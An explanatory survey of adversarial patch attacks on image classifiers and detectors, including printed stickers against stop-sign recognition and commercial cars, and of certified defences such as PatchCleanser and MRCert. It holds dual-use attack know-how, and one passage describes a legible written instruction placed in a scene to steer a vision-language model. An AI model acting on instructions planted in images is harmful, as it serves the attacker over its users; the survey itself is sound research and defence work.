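Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would turn any scene into a chosen class, wherever someone put it. They define a patch application operator A(p, x, l, t), which rotates and rescales the patch p according to t and then pastes it onto the image x at location l. The best patch is the one that maximises

E[log P(target label | A(p, x, l, t))],

where the expectation E is an average over random images, locations and transformations.

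Training approximates this average by sampling. Each step pastes the current patch onto randomly drawn images at random places, angles and sizes. It then computes how the target's probability depends on each pixel of the patch and adjusts the patch to raise that probability. The network never changes. Because the background varies, the patch cannot depend on any particular scene.

The logarithm gives more weight to scenes in which the patch does nothing than to scenes in which it nearly works. Raising the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds as much to the average as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

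The team used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared a patch trained and tested on one network, a patch trained and tested on all five together, and a black-box patch trained on four and tested on the fifth. Training on several networks discourages patterns that work only because of a quirk in one of them. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. For every patch size, they tested 400 random images with the patch at a random location.

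The trained patches worked far better than the picture of the toaster, so adding a second object to the scene does not by itself explain their success. Hiding the first object cannot explain it either, because covering a banana does not make a classifier output "toaster". *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarises the white-box results as about 90% success for a patch covering about 10% of the image. On a 224 by 224 image, that is a square of about 71 by 71 pixels.

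Brown and colleagues also disguised a patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern and shaping it like a peace sign. According to the same summary, this patch had to cover about 35% of the image to get a similar result. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) find this trade-off in most later attempts at disguise too, including patches that look like QR codes. They also describe PS-GAN, a method whose inventors claim that its patches look more natural and attack more strongly.

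Brown and colleagues printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was added to the table, VGG16 gave "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make the patch, so the test shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed, but not that it transfers to unknown classifiers.

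The sticker transferred weakly to a third-party image-recognition app, where it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not adapted the patch's colours to the printer. The app's network may also have been too different from the five used in training.

### Smaller patches in the corner

Karmon and colleagues tested how small a patch could be if it did not need to be printed. They attacked Inception v3 with a 42 by 42 pixel square in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area, and placed it near a corner to avoid covering the main object.

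In Karmon and colleagues' first experiment, each patch was made for one image, one location and one target class. Training raised the network's score for the target and lowered its score for the class it currently ranked highest. The patch values could fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which the researchers compare to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. About 79% of the patches produced the target label with at least 90% confidence, and 98% caused some error.

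These patches were extremely fragile. When Karmon and colleagues shifted one by a single pixel, the network returned to its original answer with high confidence. A patch moved to another image also failed unless they copied a border from the old image with it.

They then trained patches for 14 target classes by placing them at random locations on 100 images, much as Brown and colleagues had done. The following results are for 100 new images with the patch in the bottom right corner.

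| Result | Patch values unrestricted | Patch values between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target label with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target label most likely | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original label lost | 100% | 78.9% |

Only the patches in the last column can exist as ordinary pictures. How well they worked depended heavily on the classes involved. The "baseball" patch gave its target an average score above 0.9 on nearly all of the 40 image classes shown, while the "volcano" patch never averaged above 0.49. Almost every patch did poorly on pictures of academic gowns. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small square can imitate a class with a distinctive local texture more easily than one that depends on overall shape.

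An attack needs even less area if it only has to work on one image and can cause any wrong label. Both teams cite work by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel, chosen separately for each image, caused an error on most CIFAR-10 images, which have only 1024 pixels each.

### Whether the patch is the most salient object

Brown and colleagues attribute their results to how ImageNet classifiers learn. Each training image has one correct label even if it shows several things, so the network has to learn which item is most salient. On this account, the patch determines the predicted label because it is much more salient than any real object.

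Karmon and colleagues tested this by repairing patched images. They adjusted all the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most favoured the original class, until the network classified the image correctly again. They also tried steps that only reduced the score of the false class. If the network relied mainly on the patch, most of the changes should have been to pixels in the patch.

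They did this for 2800 patched images and found the 42 by 42 window with the greatest changes in each. When they ranked windows by the largest single change, the top window overlapped the patch in fewer than 1% of cases. When they ranked windows by the sum of the changes, it overlapped in about 0.1% of cases for the unrestricted patches and 5% for those with valid pixel values. A randomly placed window would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so the 5% figure is low but still above chance.

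Sharma and colleagues conclude that this invalidates the salience explanation, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The repair shows where small changes help most. If a patch activates the network's toaster features so strongly that a slight change to it makes no difference, the repair will mostly change other parts of the image, even though the patch determines the label. Covering the patch would show its influence more directly. The experiment is evidence against a defence that looks for patches by following these gradients.

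Object detectors provide some indirect support for Brown and colleagues' explanation. A detector proposes many regions of an image and labels each one separately, so a very conspicuous item in one region need not affect the others. Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would label their patch a toaster and still find everything else. Sharma and colleagues report that patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors, but almost any explanation in which a patch works by outweighing the rest of the image in the choice of a single label would predict the same failure. DPatch, an attack on detectors, instead trains the patch to disrupt both the positions and the labels of the bounding boxes.

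### Ten patches against 127 networks

Making a new patch for every network takes a lot of computation, so Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten reusable patches for *ImageNet-Patch*, each for a different target class. They trained the patches on three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet), then pasted them onto 5000 ImageNet images with random shifts and rotations. Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. They tested 127 networks in all.

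| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Images given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
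| Best network trained on extra data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The patches seldom produced the target label on networks not used to train them, but they still caused many errors. Inception v3 lost 28 points of accuracy, and three adversarially trained networks lost between 13 and 16.

Some of these errors probably occur because the patch covers the object. The patches could be up to 68 pixels from the image's centre in each direction. If their positions are spread evenly over that range, about one in seven covers the exact centre, where the object often is. Pintor and colleagues also tested patches with random contents. Accuracy with those patches followed ordinary accuracy closely, more so than accuracy with the trained patches did.

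The benchmark is intended as a quick first check. An attacker with a copy of a network could make a patch specifically for it, so the network's accuracy with the ready-made patches is an upper bound on its accuracy against such an attacker.

### Readable words as patches

Networks that link images with text may be vulnerable to a simpler attack, in which the patch is a legible word. CLIP, for example, learned to match web images with their captions. Captions often repeat words visible in the image, such as the name on a packet or a shop front, so learning to recognise those words helps with matching. A network that has learned to recognise words may be influenced by a handwritten note with the word "toaster" beside a banana.

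Such a note fits the patch threat model exactly, but the attacker needs no copy of the network and no optimization. The word only has to be legible, so it should withstand changes of printer, angle and distance better than a pattern that depends on precise colours. With a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, the attacker can write an instruction instead of a false name. The goal may then be a misleading answer or an unwanted action, which a count of wrong labels would miss.

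A defender can't just train the network to ignore writing, because the word on a white bottle is often the best evidence of what is inside, and a person would use it too. Whether a word changes the correct label depends on what the word is attached to. A note saying "salt" next to a banana doesn't change the banana's label, but the same note on an unmarked jar may change what people call its contents.

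### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who works with physical objects controls much less than one who edits image files. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the obstacles. The camera's distance and angle change as a car approaches a sign, and the light and weather can also change. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background. The camera may not pick up very faint changes, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour.

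Their method averages over distance, angle and light, as Brown and colleagues do, but uses real photographs of signs as well as artificial transformations. To keep the design printable, it adds a penalty for each colour, equal to the product of that colour's distances from every colour the printer can produce. If a printer had only black (0) and white (1), a grey of 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a grey of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and pure black would have none. A mask confines the changes to areas shaped like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

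Eykholt and colleagues attacked two sign classifiers they trained themselves, one on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. They photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some of the signs from a car driving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. They counted the attack as successful only if the classifier read the stop sign as the chosen speed limit.

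| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from 15 fixed positions | Success in frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the American classifier gave the stop sign with abstract stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. The method also worked on other objects. Inception v3 classified a microwave oven with a sticker on it as a phone in 90% of the photographs.

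These tests did not require the classifiers to find the sign, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand. When they chose the crop partly at random, the success rate for the abstract stickers fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, although the classifiers still misread the sign 90% and 100% of the time. The stickers also sit on the object itself. Karmon and colleagues remark that many traffic signs are little more than arrangements of coloured rectangles, so they do not find it very surprising that extra rectangles confuse a sign classifier.

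A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported the finding stated in its title. Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had studied classifiers, not detectors, and that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes the dispute and adds that attacks that work on image files often fail on physical objects. Pintor and colleagues describe APRICOT, a collection of about 1000 photographs of printed patches meant to fool detectors, taken in public places under varied light, distances and angles.

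### Commercial cars

A production car is a harder target because the attacker normally has no access to its neural network. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistent success against one commercial system in real driving, using altered speed-limit signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; NDSS 2025) tested whether published attacks work on commercial cars in general.

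The team borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limits, which gave five combinations of car and sign. The team chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, one of them a later version of the stop-sign method of Eykholt and colleagues. No code was available, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors. They then used each attack against two publicly available detectors to make the stickers, which gave 30 tests in total. In each test, they drove past the sign three times on the roof of a car park, in sunshine and at 5 miles per hour, and checked the sign shown on the car's display.

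In 28 of the 30 tests, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, the attack worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar detectors in the original papers. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. The two attacks that worked had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

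Three runs give little evidence about any single test, because an attack that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail all three in one case out of 20. The pattern across all the tests is much better evidence that these attacks do not transfer reliably.

Wang and colleagues propose that the cars' memory is one reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. Because such a car remembers a sign after a single detection, an attack has to work throughout the approach to hide a real sign, but only once to make the car detect a false one.

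They turn this into a formula. If the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in a given stretch with probability f, then

hiding succeeds with probability f^m, and a false sign with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m.

With five stretches and f = 0.5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign 97% of the time, even though both succeed in 50% of frames on average. The formula assumes the stretches are independent, but an attack that works at 20 metres probably tends to work at 15 metres too, which would make hiding easier than the formula implies.

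The researchers applied this measure to printed stop signs photographed outdoors. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the method of Eykholt and colleagues had a success rate of 57% per frame but 7% per approach. The researchers also tested transfer to six detectors, including two transformers (DETR and YOLOS), a newer type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. In these tests, the three hiding attacks averaged 39% per frame and 13% per approach. These averages do not show whether the transformers were harder to fool.

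Memory can't fully explain the results on the cars. The car that did not retain signs resisted all six attacks on it, and two attacks succeeded against a car that did retain them. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors must also matter, but Wang and colleagues could not examine the cars' networks.

The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, and less than four seconds at 30. If a sticker hides the sign with 90% probability in each second, the formula gives a success rate of 9% at 5 miles per hour and 68% at 30.

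The study does not contradict the 2019 report of a fooled car, because that report concerns signs that a car misread and Wang and colleagues tried only to make signs disappear. They did not test false signs on the cars, although these did much better than hiding in their calculations. For one published method, the estimated transfer success over a whole approach was 64% for false signs and 12% for hiding. However, an attacker who wants a car to react to a sign that should not be there can put up an ordinary copy of one, and knocking over a real sign is easier than hiding it with stickers.

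## Defences that certify predictions against patches

Early defences tried to find the patch and clean it up. Hayes, in 2018, painted over the parts of an image to which the prediction was most sensitive, and Naseer and colleagues, in 2019, smoothed areas where neighbouring pixels differed sharply. Such methods may stop patches made for an unprotected network, but an attacker who knows about the clean-up step can include it in training to search for a patch that survives it. Zhou and colleagues, in their paper on MRCert, a later defence, cite experiments that exposed the weakness of both methods. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) says that certified defences have become popular because of such attacks.

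There are too many possible patches for a proof to check each one. A 32 by 32 pixel patch has 3072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible contents has more than 7000 digits. But the attacker can't change the pixels outside the patch, so a prediction made only from those pixels stays the same whatever the patch contains. Most certified defences therefore make many predictions from different parts of the image, so that some are sure to leave out the patch wherever it is. They can allow for every position because a square patch fits into an image in only a limited number of places.

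### Counting the votes that a patch can touch

Derandomized smoothing (Levine and Feizi, 2020) classifies many narrow bands or small blocks of the image separately and takes a vote. Unlike randomized smoothing, it adds no noise and can count every vote instead of sampling them.

Suppose the defence classifies each of the 224 vertical bands 25 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image, with bands at the right edge wrapping round to the left. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps 25 + 32 − 1 = 56 of these bands, whatever its position, so it cannot change the other 168 votes.

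In the worst case, all 56 votes switch from the winning label to the runner-up. Each switch lowers the winner's total by one and raises the runner-up's by one, so the margin shrinks by 2 × 56 = 112. The prediction therefore cannot change if the winner's margin is more than twice the number of votes the patch can affect.

- With 160 votes for "dog" and 40 for "cat", the margin is 120. The worst patch leaves 104 against 96, and "dog" still wins.
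- With 150 votes against 45, the margin is 105. The worst patch could leave 94 against 101, so there is no certificate.

Each band shows only 11% of the image, which is often too little to identify the object. Wider bands show more, but the patch then touches more of them. With bands 60 pixels wide, the patch touches 91 bands, and certifying the prediction requires a margin of more than 182 out of 224 votes.

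PatchGuard, from 2021, obtains the local votes from a single network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. This is much faster than classifying every band. However, a feature can take an extreme value and outweigh many others, so PatchGuard masks suspicious features before adding up the evidence. As with bands, the basic difficulty is that a network that processes an image in small pieces classifies it less accurately.

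*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) compares derandomized smoothing and PatchGuard on ImageNet with a square patch covering 2% of the image. Derandomized smoothing had 44.4% accuracy on unpatched images and 14.0% certified accuracy, while PatchGuard had 54.6% and 26.0%. The first certified patch defence, by Chiang and colleagues, instead bounds the values in every layer of the network, which was not computationally feasible on ImageNet.

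### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser hides a small part of the image and classifies the rest, so it can use any ordinary classifier. Hiding the patch is difficult because the defender doesn't know where it is.

The method starts from a set of masks, at least one of which completely covers the patch wherever it is allowed to appear. For a 32 by 32 patch, Xiang and colleagues' formula gives 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide. Their left edges are at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, and their top edges are at the same six row numbers. The mask at column 0 spans the full width of any patch that starts between columns 0 and 32, and the mask at column 33 does the same for a patch that starts at column 33. In general, some mask will always cover the patch if the mask width is at least the patch width plus the step between masks, minus one.

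The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one of the masks applied. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each copy that received a different label, and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 predictions match the copy's own label, return that label.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

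Suppose a patch on a picture of a dog makes the network label 34 of the masked copies "cat". One other copy gets the label "fox", and the copy whose mask covers the patch gets "dog". When the defence adds second masks to the "fox" copy, one of them covers the patch and the label changes to "dog", so "fox" fails the test. The "dog" copy contains none of the patch, so its label should stay the same under every second mask.

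Xiang and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser returns the correct label for every patched version of an image if the network classifies the unpatched image correctly under every pair of masks. These pairs include each mask paired with itself, which is equivalent to applying that mask alone. The proof relies on the fact that applying a mask that covers the patch produces the same image whether or not the patch is there.

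- **Step 1 cannot return a wrong label.** At least one mask covers the patch, and the network labels that copy correctly. If all the labels agree, they are all correct.
- **Step 2 cannot return a wrong label.** Whatever the first mask hides, one of the second masks covers the patch. The result is an unpatched image under two masks, which the network labels correctly. A copy with a wrong label therefore fails the test.
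- **Step 3 cannot return a wrong label.** If the most common label were wrong, the copy whose mask covers the patch would have a different label, the correct one. That label would survive every second mask, so step 2 would already have returned it.

Certifying a test image requires no attack. The tester compares the true label with the predictions on 666 masked versions of the unpatched image, one for each of the 36 single masks and the 630 pairs of different masks.

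With a vision transformer (ViT), PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on unpatched ImageNet images, compared with 84.8% for the same transformer without the defence. Its certified accuracy against the 2% patch was 62.1%, which was higher than the earlier methods' accuracy on unpatched images.

| Defence | Accuracy on unpatched images | Certified accuracy, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
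| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ViP (votes from a transformer) | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a ViT | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The figures for ViP, a vote-counting method from 2022, come from Zhou and colleagues' MRCert paper. They suggest that part of the early weakness of vote counting was due to the networks available at the time.

For about 22% of the images, PatchCleanser gives the right label when there is no patch but cannot certify it. An attacker may be able to fool it on these images. The certification test is demanding because the network has to recognize the object with up to two 64 by 64 masks in place, each with four times the area of the patch.

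Using more masks would allow each one to be smaller, but it takes longer. The defence took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks and 79 milliseconds with four, but each of the four masks has to be 128 pixels wide, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. An unpatched image usually needs only the 36 predictions of the first round, but an attacker can slow the defence down with a patch that causes many disagreements, which can push the number towards 666. Several processors working in parallel would reduce the delay.

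### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

PatchCleanser always returns a label, whereas Minority Reports, a defence from 2020, guarantees only that it will raise an alarm when a patch has changed the label to a wrong one, which is easier to prove. The simplest form of this kind of defence raises the alarm if any one-mask prediction differs from the prediction for the whole image. If the network labels the unpatched image correctly under each mask, the mask that covers the patch will always restore the correct label, so a wrong label for the whole image will trigger the alarm. The certificate needs 36 correct predictions, one per mask, instead of the 666 that PatchCleanser needs.

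Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same masks and a patch covering 2% of the image. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, compared with about 62% for PatchCleanser. When they adjusted Minority Reports to match PatchCleanser's accuracy of about 84% on unpatched images, each defence certified about 60%.

An alarm is useful if someone can respond to it. At a checkpoint, a guard can look at the person whose face triggered it. A driverless car still has to interpret the sign after an alarm. An attacker who can't make the car misread a sign could also still trigger alarms repeatedly.

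A one-mask alarm can also miss an attack. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50 km/h sign that a network classifies correctly without a mask but as "100" under some masks. An attacker can place a patch where one of those masks would cover it, and design the patch so that the network also outputs "100" with no mask and under every other mask. All the predictions then agree, so the alarm does not go off. This gap in the proof can be exploited in practice. In the paper's experiments, almost all attacks with a 32-pixel patch succeeded on ImageNet images of this kind. Earlier detectors left about one in four ImageNet images without a certificate.

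HiCert also uses the network's confidence. It raises an alarm if any masked copy of an image gets a different label from the whole image, or the same label with confidence below a threshold. It certifies an image if every masked copy with a wrong label has confidence below that threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and, with one mask applied, the network classifies a 50 km/h sign as "100" with a confidence of 0.6. The attacker can place the patch where that mask covers it and make the network label every other copy "100". The covered patch can't affect the masked copy, so the confidence there stays at 0.6, below the threshold, and the alarm goes off. If the network had labelled that copy correctly, its disagreement with the other copies would have set off the alarm instead.

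The same argument covers images that the network gets wrong even without a patch. The earlier rule could certify just one of 8751 such images, because nearly all of them had at least one masked copy with a wrong label. For correctly classified ImageNet images and a 2% patch, HiCert reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 points to 0.1.

That gap doesn't show how often unpatched images trigger the alarm. With a threshold of 0.8, an unpatched image triggers it if a single masked copy has a confidence of 0.7, even if every copy is labelled correctly. With a threshold of 1, every image triggers it. A certified image may therefore be one that triggers the alarm whether or not it has a patch. Zhou and colleagues argue that in safety-critical systems, catching more attacks is worth having fewer usable images.

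### Recovering the label in one round

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to recover the correct label with only one round of masks. They place the masks so that each possible patch lies completely under at least k of them, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the masked predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

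They report 84.5% accuracy on unpatched ImageNet images and 75.5% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser. They quote 82.4% and 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout, which they call the most competitive earlier transformer-based defence.

The 75.5% figure should be treated as a claim for now, because the published proofs do not establish that the output rule works. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks cover a patch and how many masks are needed to achieve that coverage. Suppose six masks cover the patch, so six masked copies get the correct label, and the attacker leaves a seventh copy correctly labelled too. If all the other copies agree on a wrong label, no label appears exactly six times, and the defence returns the wrong one. PatchCleanser's second round prevents this failure. The 75.5% figure is close to the 74.3% for Minority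 Reports, perhaps because both defences depend on predictions under single masks.

Lyu and colleagues emphasise that the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than to its square. But their masks are smaller, 48 pixels wide for this patch, and their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1176 of them, whereas PatchCleanser needs at most 666 predictions.

### Images that may already have a patch

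PatchCleanser's certificates are for labelled, unpatched test images. In use, the operator doesn't know the true label or whether the image has been patched. One could replace the true label with the network's prediction for the whole image and check all pairs of masks as before. Zhou and colleagues show in the MRCert paper that this check always fails if a patch has changed the network's prediction for a certifiable image, because the mask over the patch restores the original label, which disagrees with the prediction for the whole image.

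Yatsura and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a defence can, in principle, certify its prediction for an image that may contain a patch. The original image differs from the received one only inside the patch. If the defence provably returns the same label for every image that differs from the received one by a single patch, it must therefore return that label for the original too.

MRCert certifies predictions against patches using up to four masks at a time. If a patch has changed an image's predicted label, MRCert looks for a mask after which no combination of three more masks changes the prediction. The first mask removes the actual patch, and the other three allow for a second patch elsewhere, which the proof has to consider. If the network labels an unpatched image correctly under every combination of four masks, MRCert can certify both that image and every patched version of it. Zhou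 and colleagues call the share of such images round-trip certified accuracy.

The following results are for ImageNet. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT is a vote-counting defence.

| Defence | Patch width | Accuracy on unpatched images | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Not possible |
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
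| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Not possible |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The team also attacked 500 images with real patches. Among the images on which a 16-pixel patch fooled the unprotected network, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE did so for none. Across all 500 images, however, PatchCURE recovered the correct label more often (67.6% compared with 62.4%), so MRCert gives up some accuracy to tell the operator which answers are safe. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, about 2.4 seconds per image.

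The certificate guarantees only that the defence would give the unpatched image the same label. If that label is wrong, the operator receives a certified wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues describe the same problem for l_p certificates.

### Objects that a mask can hide

Masking works badly when a small part of the image determines the label. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma et al., 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A small network with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 1.7%, and a ResNet-50 had 4.8%, although both classified about 98% or 99% of unpatched signs correctly without the defence.

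In the small network, each of the four masks over the middle of the sign caused errors on 50% to 59% of images, while a mask near the border caused errors on about 3%. With the digits hidden, speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate.

Saxena and colleagues left the defence unchanged and retrained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of its masks. Half the time, they chose one of the two masks from the 16 nearest the centre. The defence's proof holds for any classifier, so it still applied to the retrained networks.

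| Network and training | Accuracy on unpatched signs with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on patched signs without defence | Accuracy on patched signs with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

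For networks with ordinary training, PatchCleanser made the results on patched signs slightly worse because the networks misclassified so many of the masked copies. The results in the last two columns are for patches designed against the undefended networks, so an attacker who accounts for the defence may do better.

The improvement in certified accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison probably overstates it a little. Xiang and colleagues fine-tune their own networks on images with squares blanked out, whereas the baseline networks here had no such training. The team trained each network once and tested it on 2000 images, using only digital patches.

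Jacob and colleagues found a similar problem in photographs with several labels, where many objects are small enough for a mask to hide. Their method, PatchDEMUX, treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question ("is there a bicycle?") and protects each answer with PatchCleanser. One network can predict all the labels at once, so the number of masked predictions need not grow with the number of labels.

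They also use the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three labels is certified on its own. If only a patch at the bottom left can affect "dog" and "bicycle", and only one near the top can affect "people", then no single patch can remove all three labels.

Jacob and colleagues measure performance by average precision, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels the network finds. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 classes, the network scored 91.1% without a defence and 85.3% with one. The certified score against a 2% patch was 41.8% when they treated the labels separately and 44.9% when they accounted for the patch's location. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, the defended network scored 92.6% and the certified score was 56.0%.

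### The size, shape and number of patches

All of these guarantees assume a maximum patch size. If an attacker uses a larger patch, there may be no mask that covers it, and the proof no longer applies. Defending against larger patches requires larger masks, and fewer predictions can then be certified. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1% for a 64 by 64 pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112 by 112 pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

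The usual test, with a patch covering 2% of the image, is rather mild. Brown and colleagues' printable patches needed about five times that area to work reliably. A sticker also takes up more of the image as the camera gets closer, and halving the distance roughly quadruples its area.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape of the patch. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who can use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, including a strip two pixels high that runs across its full width. They showed that six mask shapes are enough to cover all these rectangles. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be square.

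Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%. With two patches, the masks have to be applied in pairs, and certification requires correct predictions under every combination of four masks. The stop-sign attacks of Eykholt and colleagues would be even harder to certify against, because some used several separate stickers and one used a poster that a mask could cover only by hiding the whole sign.

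## Whether robustness to one threat carries over to another

Defences such as PatchCleanser protect against a patch by masking it. They can't fully hide an l_infinity perturbation, because it may alter every pixel and part of it remains whichever mask they apply. Certificates for l_p perturbations don't usefully extend to patches, which lie far outside any l_p ball that a certificate can usefully cover. A defence may still help in practice against threats it has no proof against. Most of the evidence on this concerns adversarial training against l_p perturbations.

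### Adversarial training and new photographs

Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on a new test set. It lay almost exactly on the line that relates ordinary networks' accuracy on the original images to their accuracy on the new ones, so its training gave it no extra protection against the change of test set. Such training can also reduce accuracy on the new images, because it reduces accuracy on the original ones. On that line, a drop from 93% to 87% on the original images lowers the predicted accuracy on the new ones from 84% to 74%.

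Video is the main exception in the tests by Taori and colleagues. On the stricter video score, which counts the worst of several neighbouring frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the trend on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points above it on YTBB-Robust.

Even so, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on the worst frames than a ResNet-50 with standard training, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second. When there is no attacker, the standard network is the better choice for video. EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on extra images, was highly accurate and exceeded the trend by 2.4 and 7.4 points.

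Adversarial training can help with some artificial corruptions and hurt with others. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on 15 kinds of corruption. It did better than an ordinary network on average, especially on blur. On the most severe change of contrast, however, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 86% for the ordinary network. Testing only l_p perturbations would not have revealed this weakness.

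### Why errors in noise imply nearby errors

There is a geometric reason why robustness to l_2 perturbations and robustness to random noise tend to go together. Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly, and the boundary beyond which it makes errors is a flat plane at distance d. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ moves the image in every direction at once, but only the component at right angles to the plane can carry it across. That component is normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate in noise, μ, is therefore Φ(−d/σ), and solving for d gives

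d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 from the clean image. On CIFAR-10, a typical noise vector at this level has an l_2 norm of 5.5. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is, even though 99% of the noisy copies are classified correctly. This is why random noise can seem harmless while a much smaller adversarial change causes an error.

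Randomized smoothing would certify the same distance, 0.23, as the radius for a vote of 0.99 against 0.01, but that certificate covers the vote over noisy copies of the input, not the underlying network's own prediction.

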